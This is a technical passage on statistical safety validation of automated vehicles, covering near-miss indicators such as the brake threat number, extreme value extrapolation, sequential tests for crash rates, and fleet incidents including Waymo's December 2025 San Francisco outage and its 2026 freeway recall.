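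The company must then revise every part of the safety case that relied on the claim, including its estimate of pedestrian collisions. An SPI below its threshold is weaker evidence because the 38 late detections include only pedestrians whom the cars eventually detected. A car that fails to detect pedestrians at all could therefore have a very low SPI.

### How common indicators mislead

Hard braking is easy to measure, but how well it indicates crash risk depends on the road surface. If a car records any braking of 6 m/s² or more, a late reaction on dry asphalt will trigger a recording. On ice, the tyres may allow only 2 m/s², so the car can slide into a junction without triggering one. A fleet's hard-braking rate could therefore fall in winter as its crash risk rises.

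Time to collision ignores how much braking a car needs. The brake threat number (BTN) compares the braking needed with the braking available:

required deceleration = deceleration of the vehicle ahead + (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

BTN = required deceleration / maximum deceleration

At a BTN of 1, the car must brake as hard as it can to avoid a collision, and above 1, braking cannot prevent one. The table shows three cars approaching a stationary vehicle. Each can decelerate at up to 9.82 m/s², the value that Nilsson and colleagues use.

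| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration | BTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 1 s | 1 m/s² | 0.10 |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 0.51 |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 1 s | 10 m/s² | 1.02 |

All three cars are one second from a collision. The slowest can stop by braking lightly, but the fastest can't stop in time. In the field data that Nilsson and colleagues analysed, most of the 1,000 shortest times to collision came from cars travelling below 36 km/h, while almost none of the 1,000 highest BTNs did.

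The BTN also has weaknesses. If the road is so wet that a car can brake at only 5 m/s², and the car needs all of that braking, its true BTN is 1, but a calculation that assumes 9.82 m/s² gives 0.51. A car five metres behind a lorry and travelling at the same speed has a BTN of zero until the lorry brakes. Åsljung (2022) points out in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that headway, the distance or time to the vehicle ahead, does show this exposure to sudden events.

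In privately owned cars, counting only minimal risk manoeuvres can hide a problem, because a driver who responds to the takeover request prevents the manoeuvre. Suppose a fleet issues 1,000 takeover requests a month and drivers ignore 2% of them, which leads to 20 manoeuvres. An update then doubles the requests to 2,000 but also makes the warning louder, so drivers ignore only 1%. There are still 20 manoeuvres, although the system now reaches its limits twice as often. Counting the requests as well would reveal this.

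A software change that makes driving more dangerous can even reduce traffic-rule violations. For example, one version might cross a solid centre line when no traffic is coming to give a cyclist plenty of room, while the next stays in its lane and passes 60 centimetres from her handlebars. The newer version commits fewer violations but puts the cyclist at greater risk.

### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

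Even a good threat metric only measures how close the cars came to colliding. Analysts can use it to estimate a collision rate with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events rarer than any in the data. Civil engineers, who were among the first to use the theory, can estimate from a few years of sea-level records how often the sea will flood over a wall of a given height.

For rear-end collisions, the procedure is as follows:

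1. Choose a threat metric with a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable. For the BTN, this value is 1.
2. Record the highest value in each encounter. Nilsson and colleagues kept these peaks at least 30 seconds apart to avoid counting one encounter twice.
3. Set a high threshold and keep only the peaks above it, called exceedances.
4. Fit a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which those peaks pass the threshold.
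5. Use the curve to calculate how often a peak would reach the collision value.

The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a wide range of data, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, much as averages of large samples follow the normal distribution. Its density is

f(x) = (1/σ) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ − 1)

Here x is the value of the metric and u is the threshold. The scale σ sets how far a typical peak goes beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly still higher peaks become rare. If a peak has passed u, the probability that it also passes x is

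P = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, no peak can exceed u − σ/ξ. If ξ is positive, extreme peaks are more common than when ξ is zero.

Suppose a fleet has 200 peaks above a BTN of 0.6 in every 100,000 km, and the fitted scale is 0.08. The distance from the threshold to a collision, 0.4, is five times the scale. With a shape of −0.1, the chance that an exceedance reaches 1 is (1 − 0.5)^10, or about one in 1,000. Multiplying by 200 gives about 0.2 collisions per 100,000 km. The result changes sharply with the shape:

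| Shape ξ | Chance that an exceedance reaches 1 | Collisions per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | 3.5 |

Changing the shape parameter from −0.1 to 0 raises the estimated collision rate almost sevenfold. With 200 exceedances, the 95% margin of error on the shape parameter is about ±0.13, too wide to distinguish these two values. With 1,500 exceedances, from 750,000 km of driving, the margin shrinks to about ±0.05. A thousand cars that each drive 80 km a day can cover that distance in under ten days, so the method suits a fleet better than a small test programme. But even if the scale parameter were known exactly, a shape parameter between −0.05 and 0.05 would be consistent with 0.6 to 2.3 collisions per 100,000 km.

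Choosing the threshold is difficult even with more data. If it is too low, the curve mostly describes ordinary driving, which may be a poor guide to emergencies, and if it is too high, few exceedances remain. Analysts usually try many thresholds, look for a range in which the fitted shape stays constant, and use the lowest threshold in that range.

### Åsljung's tests on human driving

Åsljung, then a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested the method before he had access to an automated fleet. Nilsson and colleagues report that test drivers drove 250,000 km in Europe, mainly in Germany and Sweden, on urban, rural and motorway roads. Radar and cameras tracked the vehicles ahead 40 times a second, which gave about 130,000 BTN peaks. The team checked the 1,400 most extreme peaks on video and removed those caused by sensor errors, because a few false values at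 the top can distort the extrapolation.

They chose human driving because crash statistics provide an answer to compare with. From German figures, they calculated that a driver runs into the vehicle ahead about once in 3.85 million km. The BTN data gave the following estimates:

| BTN threshold | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km | not stated |
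| 0.26 | 5.7 million km | 0.83 million km |
| 0.351 | over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km |

Each of these thresholds looked plausible, yet the longest estimate is more than 6,000 times the shortest. Nilsson and colleagues suspect that the data mix two kinds of behaviour: drivers let moderately risky situations develop but act decisively when a collision is close. The highest peaks would then bunch together, and extrapolating from them would make collisions look extremely rare. They expect a smaller difference in automated cars, but an ADS with a separate emergency-braking function could still behave in two distinct ways.

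The 3.85 million km benchmark also looks doubtful. Germans drove about 740 billion km in 2014 and had some 384,000 rear-end collisions, or one for every 1.93 million km. Nilsson and colleagues double this distance because each collision involves two vehicles, only one of which causes it. But each rear-end collision has only one vehicle that hits another from behind, so the undoubled figure seems right. It still fits the two lower thresholds reasonably well, but it falls below the 95% confidence range for the highest threshold, which starts at 2.8 million km.

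In another analysis of the same driving, three automatic methods chose the threshold. One chose 0.337, which left only 176 peaks and gave a shape parameter of −0.09. The others chose 0.17 and 0.19, which left thousands of peaks and gave shape parameters of 0.10 and 0.13. Nilsson and colleagues use the 176 peaks to infer, with 95% confidence, that the average distance between collisions is more than 3.74 million km. Showing this by counting crashes would take 11.2 million km of crash-free driving, 45 times the distance driven.

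This saving is impressive only if the inference is correct. Average drivers seem to have a rear-end collision every 1.93 million km, so the test drivers would have to drive almost twice as far between such collisions. That is possible, since they were trained and rested, but the extrapolation could equally be too optimistic.

The comparison between metrics is more convincing. For time to collision, the automatic methods agreed on a threshold of about 2.5 seconds, and the fitted shape was between −0.17 and −0.19. With that shape, the curve ends before it reaches zero seconds, which implies that these drivers would never have a rear-end collision. Even the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range gave this absurd result. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016), in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already found in a smaller sample that a metric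 tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable was more robust. A likely reason is that the same BTN represents a similar degree of danger at different speeds, whereas one second to collision can be harmless at one speed and too late to avoid a crash at another.

Time to collision can work where it better matches the danger. Nilsson and colleagues cite a simulator study of overtaking, where it measures how long the driver has left before an oncoming car arrives. The number of head-on collisions extrapolated from these times was close to the number that occurred.

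### From test drivers to automated cars

An automated car may follow a different curve from a human driver, so a method that works on human data may not work for an ADS. Åsljung later used extreme value theory to design a monitor for deployed fleets, and also simulated a simple system that keeps its distance and can brake in an emergency. When other cars cut in ahead, the usual BTN was too pessimistic because it assumes that everyone's acceleration stays constant, so that a car braking briefly as it changes lanes is expected to brake to a standstill. A version calculated afterwards from how the encounter actually developed gave a quarter as many failures.

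In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) apply the BTN method to field data from Volvo cars. Their main change is to use several criteria at once to choose the threshold, which was the choice that mattered most in the earlier studies. They estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. This shows that a manufacturer can run the procedure on real vehicle data, but a confidence interval doesn't test whether the predicted collisions would occur. Their framework is meant for both automated driving and driver assistance, but a manufacturer can't apply a result from assisted driving to the same car driving itself.

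Some estimates for automated vehicles look far too high. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* extrapolates from recordings of such vehicles in the United States and Singapore and predicts 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million km (3.7 to 6 per million miles). This is at least five times the rate of all injury crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. The vehicles, streets and years differ, so the comparison can't show how large the error is, but it suggests that analysts should check such estimates against real crashes before using them to judge a fleet.

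The BTN also covers only a small part of a robotaxi's risk. A BTN for the vehicle ahead can't predict crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind, and Jang found these far more common than crashes in which the robotaxi hits the vehicle ahead. It doesn't cover collisions with a cyclist crossing from the side either. A company would need a metric for each type of collision, with enough exceedances to fit each curve.

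A metric that predicts collision rates badly can still help find dangerous situations. In subset simulation, a developer runs random scenarios, keeps those that came closest to a collision, creates variations of them and repeats the process. Åsljung found that the choice of metric mattered less in subset simulation than in extreme value theory, because the metric only has to rank scenarios correctly. Similarly, a fleet operator can use time to collision to select clips for review without relying on it to predict how many people the cars will hit.

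### Crashes without a preceding near miss

Extreme value theory assumes that collisions are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. A perception failure can break this assumption. If a car never detects a lorry stopped in its lane, the BTN it calculates stays at zero until the impact.

In the earlier example, the fitted curve with a shape of −0.1 predicts 0.2 collisions per 100,000 km. Suppose that once every 200,000 km, on average, the cars also fail completely to detect a stopped vehicle and hit it. The true rate is then 0.7 collisions per 100,000 km, three and a half times the estimate. There is a 61% chance that 100,000 km of driving will include no such crash, and therefore no evidence of the problem.

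Nilsson and colleagues accept that the method covers only crash causes that show up in the threat metric. In human driving, these include short following distances and inattention, but probably not heart attacks. In an automated car, late detection raises the BTN, while the failure of one control unit may have no effect on it as long as a backup is working. They conclude that developers must separately estimate the causes the metric misses and show that each is rare enough. They think this is easier for automated cars than for human drivers, because engineers can test the error rates of many components. Such tests cover only failures that the engineers have thought of.

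Another reply is that whatever makes a car miss some objects entirely often makes it detect others late. If dark clothing makes the car detect most pedestrians somewhat late and a few not at all, the late detections will produce near misses that serve as a warning. When a car first detects a lorry at 15 metres, engineers can also use the data on the server to work out where the lorry was in earlier images and what the BTN really was. Neither approach helps with an object that the software fails to recognise at any distance.

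Developers can also try to measure the perception failures themselves. Schubert and colleagues discuss a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where the probability of a missed detection matters most but the car cannot measure it while driving. They suggest substitutes, such as disagreement between neural networks processing the same scene, along with the weather, time of day and speed. A student thesis, *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, fits extreme value models directly to a detector's errors in a driving simulator, which supplies the true position of every object. Those true positions are not available on the road, and networks trained on similar data may all predict with high confidence that a lane is clear when it is not.

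Once a fleet has had some crashes, analysts can look back at the approach to each one and measure what share came without warning. If 20 of 60 crashes had no dangerous brake threat number (BTN) or other warning beforehand, near misses can account for at most two thirds of the crash rate. Analysts can't make this check for a fleet with few crashes, so an estimate extrapolated from its near misses shouldn't count as an upper limit on its risk.

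### Tuning the software to the indicator

An indicator can also stop reflecting crash risk because engineers try to improve it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A crude way to eliminate hard-braking events is to limit deceleration to 5 m/s². Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s detects a stationary vehicle 18 metres ahead and needs to brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop in time. Without the limit, it avoids the collision but records a hard-braking event, whereas with the limit it records no event and hits the vehicle at about 24 km/h.

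No sensible company would do this on purpose, but ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. Suppose that in the fleet with 200 exceedances and about 0.2 collisions per 100,000 km, 190 of the exceedances come from following too closely, and one in 2,000 of these ends in a collision. The other ten come from late detections, and one in 100 of these does. Engineers tune the software to keep BTN below 0.6. The vehicles then leave longer gaps and the 190 exceedances fall to 19, but the late detections continue as before.

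Exceedances have dropped by 86%, from 200 to 29, but the expected number of collisions has dropped by only 44%, from 0.195 to 0.11. The tuning made the cars safer, but an analyst who assumed that collisions fell in proportion to exceedances would predict 0.03 collisions, about a quarter of the true figure. Fitting a new curve would be better, although its shape would be very uncertain with only 29 exceedances.

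To protect an indicator, a company can exclude some metrics from the targets that engineers tune for and use them only to check the result. It can also sort near misses by cause, as in this example, and estimate how often each kind leads to a crash. If its engineers then reduce late detections from ten to five, the expected number of collisions falls by another 0.05, though the total number of exceedances hardly changes.

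## Shared faults and the decision to restrict a fleet

A company that sorts its near misses by cause may find that dozens happened on one wet evening, in cars that all made the same mistake. A storm or a power cut can expose the same weakness across the whole fleet within hours. The usual margins of error are then too narrow, and the company may have to decide whether to restrict thousands of cars before it has much evidence.

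### Why a hundred events can count as ten

A shared fault is a defect in every vehicle that uses the same software, map or remote service. It makes events cluster only when something triggers it in many cars at once. If the cars misread a rare sign but come across it at random times, the misreadings still follow the Poisson model.

Suppose a fleet has 100 unexpected stops in a year. If the stops are independent, the standard error of the count, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √100, or 10. But suppose the stops came in ten storms that each stopped ten cars. The number of storms then varies by chance, with a standard error of √10, or about 3.2. Each storm adds ten stops, so the standard error of the count is about 32. The 100 records are therefore only as informative about the yearly rate as ten independent stops.

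When groups differ in size, analysts can estimate the uncertainty in the total count by squaring the size of each group, adding the squares and taking the square root. Fifty single stops and one group of fifty on a single evening give √(50 + 2,500), or about 50, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from that evening.

An analyst who treats stops as independent when they come in groups will raise too many false alarms. Suppose a company expects 100 stops a year and restricts the fleet if there are 120 or more. If the stops are independent, chance alone produces that many in about 3% of years. If storms cause the stops, ten at a time, the company expects ten storms a year and restricts the fleet after twelve, which happens by chance in about 30% of years.

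It can be hard to tell which events share a cause. Two stops at the same bridge in the same hour clearly do, but stops in two cities on different days may also come from one defect. As a rough check, analysts can compare the variance of the daily counts with their mean, which are about equal when events are independent. If a fleet averages four stops a day with a variance of 40, the counts vary as much as if the stops came in groups of ten. Changes in weather and mileage also add to the variance.

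### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

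- As early as noon, some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number, and the assistants took longer to answer.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

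Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops happened away from dark signals and had other causes, such as congested merges. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

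The official accounts mostly agree with the filing. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to count each stop as a separate car. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

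According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

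At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, but a hypothetical example shows how a backlog can grow. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to answer. The backlog's growth slows only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send requests.

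The delay for each car therefore depends on how many others need help, which a test with one car at one dark signal can't show. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Thousands of successful crossings would have supported that view, but they couldn't show what would happen when a large part of the fleet needed help at once. Koopman told reporters he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

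For a risk estimate, the 1,593 stops are close to a single event. They show in detail what a large blackout can do to this fleet but give almost no information about how often one will happen. With one such outage in a year of driving, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about one in 40 years to more than five a year.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Engineers who want to catch the next shared fault early will check their data every day, but each check increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst uses a standard test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when she runs it once on a fleet whose crash rate hasn't changed. If she runs it ten times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, and acts on the first alarm, that chance rises to about 19%.

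Ten separate experiments would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower here because each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. If she never stops looking, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to end a trial early because a treatment is harming patients. As Åsljung notes, they have long used sequential tests, whose limits account for repeated checks of the data. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic sequential test in 1945.

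### Wald's test for a crash rate

To use Wald's test, a company first chooses an acceptable crash rate λ₀ and an unacceptable one λ₁. After n million miles and k crashes, its analysts calculate how many times more probable the data are at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = (λ₁/λ₀)^k × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)n)

Each crash raises the ratio, and each mile without a crash lowers it. The company also chooses a false-alarm probability α and a missed-detection probability β. It raises an alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clears the fleet when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise collects more data.

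Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 crash per million miles and the unacceptable rate is 2, with a false-alarm probability of 5% and a missed-detection probability of 10%. The ratio is then 2^k × e^(−n), and the limits are 0.9/0.05 = 18 and 0.1/0.95 = 0.105. Taking logarithms turns them into two straight lines:

alarm if k ≥ 1.44n + 4.17

clear if k ≤ 1.44n − 3.25

| Million miles driven | Clear the fleet | Collect more data | Raise an alarm |
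|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not yet possible | 0–7 crashes | 8 or more |
| 4 | 2 or fewer | 3–9 | 10 or more |
| 6 | 5 or fewer | 6–12 | 13 or more |
| 8 | 8 or fewer | 9–15 | 16 or more |
| 10 | 11 or fewer | 12–18 | 19 or more |

If the true rate is 2 crashes per million miles, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 2 × ln 2 − 1, or 0.386, per million miles. It must reach ln 18, or 2.89, to trigger an alarm. The test wrongly clears the fleet in one case out of ten, when the logarithm falls to −2.25, so the average final value is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25, or 2.38. Dividing this by 0.386 gives an average of about 6 million miles before a decision, during which the fleet has about 12 crashes. If the true rate is 1, a decision takes about 6.5 million miles on average. A test with a fixed end and the same error probabilities would need over 12 million.

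Waymo's fleet covers about four million miles a week, so a fleet of that size would need about a week and a half. A thousand cars that each drive 50 miles a day would need four months. Either fleet would have about 12 crashes by then, six more than it would have at the acceptable rate. For deaths, with an acceptable rate of 1 per 100 million miles and an unacceptable rate of 2, the same calculation gives 600 million miles and 12 deaths.

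Wald's test ends when it clears the fleet, but the next software update may make the cars more dangerous. If the analysts keep the test running instead, the good record from before the update delays the alarm. Quality engineers often use a variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With an alarm limit of 18, CUSUM detects a doubled rate after 5.6 million miles on average. Because it never ends, it also keeps producing false alarms, about one every 60 million miles in this example. A fleet of Waymo's size would have one every three or four months.

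Clusters of crashes distort both versions. If five cars drive into the same flooded underpass, the ratio rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, which is more than enough to trigger an alarm. The company should keep its cars out of the underpass, but it would be wrong to conclude that the fleet's crash rate had doubled everywhere. Its analysts could count the five crashes as one event when they test the overall rate, and investigate them separately as a likely shared fault.

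### A monitor that uses near misses

Twelve is a lot of crashes to wait for before raising an alarm, so Åsljung, Zandén and Fredriksson designed a fleet monitor that applies sequential tests to near misses. The monitor uses extreme value theory to fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters, and estimates the mean time between failures from that curve. As new data arrive, it repeatedly tests whether that time meets the safety requirement, and stops the system if it doesn't.

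In the earlier example of a fleet with 200 near misses and 0.2 collisions per 100,000 km, Wald's test would need about 3 million km and 12 collisions to detect that collisions had doubled. If near misses also doubled, the same test could detect that increase after about 3,000 km and 12 near misses. The monitor can also respond to a change in severity. If the scale of the fitted curve rose from 0.08 to 0.10, the predicted collision rate would increase sixfold even if the near-miss rate stayed the same.

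A real fleet probably wouldn't save this much. Forty cars can drive 3,000 km in a day, so a single day of rain might set off the alarm. The saving also disappears if collisions increase without near misses becoming more frequent or more severe.

The three researchers tested their near-miss monitor against a reactive one, which counts failures, in a simulated field trial of a simple car-following system. The near-miss monitor stopped inadequate systems much sooner, which reduced the risk to other road users. In his summary of the study, Åsljung calls the reduction significant but gives no figure.

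The less pessimistic version of the brake threat number (BTN), which is calculated after each encounter, reduced the risk by about as much as the usual version. A company that used it should therefore withdraw fewer safe systems without losing much protection.

Nobody has shown that the monitor works on the road, and Åsljung left field tests to future work. Wu and colleagues have since applied extreme value theory to data from Volvo cars, but to estimate a failure rate rather than to decide when a fleet should stop. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the data may not meet the theory's mathematical requirements, which significantly threatens the validity of such estimates. If the curve has the wrong form, more driving will only narrow the monitor's estimate around the wrong collision rate.

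### Choosing how much to restrict

After an alarm, a company can investigate while the cars keep driving, exclude an operating condition, slow the rollout of new software or stop the fleet. It can justify the less disruptive responses with weaker evidence. An investigation takes some engineers a few days, so the company might accept a 20% chance of starting one needlessly. In the worked case, this would lower the alarm limit from 18 to 4.5 and cut the distance needed to detect a doubled crash rate from about 6 million miles to about 3 million. The company could keep the limit of 18 for taking cars off the road.

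Excluding a condition works if the danger is confined to it and the cars can detect it. In the BMW example from Werling and colleagues, an exclusion can be as narrow as a single road section where minimal risk manoeuvres cluster.

Checking many places causes false alarms, just as checking many times does. Suppose a manufacturer watches 5,000 road sections, each with an expected 0.5 stops a month. If it closes every section that has four or more in a month, it will close about nine a month by chance. Raising the threshold to six would reduce that to about one every 14 months, but the manufacturer would take longer to notice a section that had become dangerous. BMW can tolerate some false alarms because the person in the driver's seat can drive through the closed section.

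Slowing a rollout reduces the number of extra crashes that happen while crash reports are collected and checked. If that takes two weeks, a fleet that drives four million miles a week covers another eight million and, at the doubled rate, has eight more crashes than at the acceptable rate. If only a tenth of the cars have the new version, there is less than one extra crash. The other cars also provide a comparison on the same days and in the same weather, which makes it easier to tell a software fault from a week of storms. Wald's test still takes about 12 crashes to detect the doubled rate, whether a tenth of the fleet or all of it has the new version.

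### Waymo's suspension of freeway driving

In the spring of 2026, Waymo twice restricted where its cars could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and began a review. It restricted freeway driving until the company put measures in place, including better recognition of freeway closures.

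On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall (The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026)). The recall covered all 3,871 robotaxis with Waymo's fifth-generation system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* calls it the company's second in under two months, after one for cars that could drive onto flooded roads.

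The 13 events fell on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. The standard error of the count is therefore √(1 + 25 + 49), or about 8.7, compared with 3.6 for independent events. That is too uncertain to give a useful yearly rate, but Waymo didn't need one. Five similar errors in one day are strong evidence of a shared fault, and driving through a closed lane at freeway speed is dangerous even if nobody has been hurt yet. When a few events are enough to identify a dangerous fault, waiting for a statistical test only allows more events to happen.

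The April restriction applied to Phoenix, as The American Bazaar reports, but a shared fault is present in every city where the software is used. Limiting a restriction to one city makes sense if the cause is local, such as a contractor's unusual signs or an error in the map. The Bay Area events differed in detail, and Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Even so, with hindsight, it would have been better in April to keep cars away from freeway construction in every city. The May suspension was broader than that but still let the cars drive on ordinary streets.

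### Missed danger and needless withdrawal

Withdrawing a fleet can make the public less safe as well as costing the company money. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its fleet has about 2.7 injury crashes a week. A fault that doubled the rate would raise this to 5.4, but by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. Stopping the fleet in response to such a fault, even a real one, would therefore add almost ten injury crashes a week if every passenger travelled with an average human driver instead.

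Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, so stopping the fleet would do less harm than this estimate suggests. The comparison also uses an average for all injury crashes, which could hide a condition in which the cars are much more dangerous than human drivers, or a fault that kills. The comparison is a good reason to prefer a narrow exclusion when the company understands the fault. If a fault could kill people and the company can't tell where it will occur next, the fleet should stop.

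Stopping hundreds of robotaxis is also dangerous if the company does it badly. A central command that made every car halt in its lane would block the streets, as the power outage did. In December, Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves. This requires free kerb space, a working mobile network and staff to fetch the cars that can't move, and a disaster may make these unavailable when the company needs them. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

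Koopman also thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo apologised at the hearing, but it had told the utilities commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. Waymo's own timeline supports Koopman on the delay, since requests surged almost an hour before the suspension. In the example with ten assistants, 550 cars would be waiting by the time of the suspension if the fleet were large enough. Stopping at noon, when the first signals went dark, would have avoided the problem but also ended a service that worked for another five hours.

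The number of requests is a better trigger than the first dark signal or the first blocked street. A company knows how many requests its assistants can answer, so it can stop accepting new trips before requests reach that limit. In the example, it might do so at 16 requests a minute, while the assistants can still help cars finish their trips and park. Waymo says it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It is unclear how well the alert works in a large emergency. A San Francisco supervisor has since submitted a letter of inquiry about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026 (KQED), which may have had a different cause.

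## Correcting the software and re-estimating its risk

Keeping cars off flooded or closed roads limits the harm a fault can do, but the fault stays in the software until engineers remove it. Once they do, the fleet runs different software, so analysts have to decide how much of their earlier evidence still applies.

### From a group of near misses to a new release

Suppose a company runs 2,000 robotaxis. In one month, event triggers save 40 clips of the cars braking or swerving late beside parked delivery lorries. Reviewers notice that the lorry's tail lift (a steel platform that lowers goods to the street) is down in 26 clips. They treat those 26 as one finding and sort the other 14 into separate groups, such as clips in which a door opens.

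Engineers rebuild one of the 26 approaches in simulation and run it several thousand times with different light, speeds, angles and platform heights. The simulated car detects the platform late mainly when it approaches from directly behind, where only the platform's thin edge is visible. The engineers find that labellers of the training data had drawn each lorry's outline only as far as its rear doors, so the network never learned to treat a lowered platform as part of the lorry.

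The engineers relabel the images, add more examples of lowered lifts and retrain the network. The quickest correction would be a rule that keeps cars two metres further from parked lorries, but on narrow streets this would push the cars into oncoming traffic.

Retraining can change how a network responds even to things it used to handle well, so the engineers run the new version through all the scenarios that earlier versions passed. Suppose the new version brakes for the steel plates that cover roadworks because they look like lowered lifts. The engineers add examples of the plates to the training data and test again. They also drive the car up to a real lorry on a test track, because real lidar may detect a thin steel edge less well than simulated lidar.

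The company then installs the new version in 100 cars. If the whole fleet meets 13,000 lowered lifts a month, the old version had 2 near misses per 1,000 encounters. The 100 cars will meet about 650 lifts in a month and would have 1.3 near misses at the old rate. Even if the retraining achieved nothing, they would have a 27% chance of having none. This first stage can expose obvious new problems, such as cars that stop for every drain cover, but it can't show that the fix works. With 500 cars, the company would expect 6.5 near misses at the old rate, so a month without any would be strong evidence of an improvement. After such a month, it can update the remaining cars.

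The finding should change the risk estimate as well as the software. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* (2023), from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes how developers can use fleet data to confirm their initial risk assumptions and prompt improvements. In this example, the developers may have assumed in their safety case that cars detect parked vehicles late once in 10,000 encounters. That assumption was false for lowered lifts, and it may also be false for loading ramps and the forks of forklifts.

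People do much of this work by hand. *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft with the chipmaker NXP, proposes an architecture that would automate part of it. Each car runs several complete driving systems in parallel, and a supervising program compares what they detect and plan. If the systems repeatedly classify an object ahead differently, the car can upload the data for analysis across the fleet. The software also turns hazardous situations into scenario files in a standard format, which engineers can replay in a simulator before the manufacturer sends out a targeted update. A new driving system can run beside a proven one before taking control.

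Selva Kumar used simulated towns and two existing driving systems to test the part that finds hazards. It identified situations such as following too closely, but also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. In one town, both driving systems failed to detect a bicycle, so comparing them could not flag that fault for correction.

### Why updates pass through the manufacturer

According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq, the United Nations rules of June 2026 exclude learning inside the vehicle that changes its driving behaviour in real time, and they require manufacturers to maintain processes for software updates. Such learning could in principle let a car skip most of these steps by adapting to its own near misses. Manufacturers can still train new software on fleet data, as long as it reaches the cars as an update.

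One good reason for this rule is that it lets analysts combine the cars' records in the usual way. If 2,000 cars each learned separately, they would soon be running 2,000 different versions of the software. A car that drives 50 miles a day covers about 18,000 miles a year. Even after a year without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be about 160 per million miles, far above the rate of any robotaxi fleet discussed so far.

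A car that modified its own software would also bypass the tests that revealed the braking for steel plates. It might start braking for the plates as soon as it learned to avoid tail lifts, and after a crash, investigators would first have to work out which software it had been running.

Under the rule, a car that could adapt in minutes must wait days or weeks for an update. Central updates can also spread a new fault to every car, so companies install them in stages.

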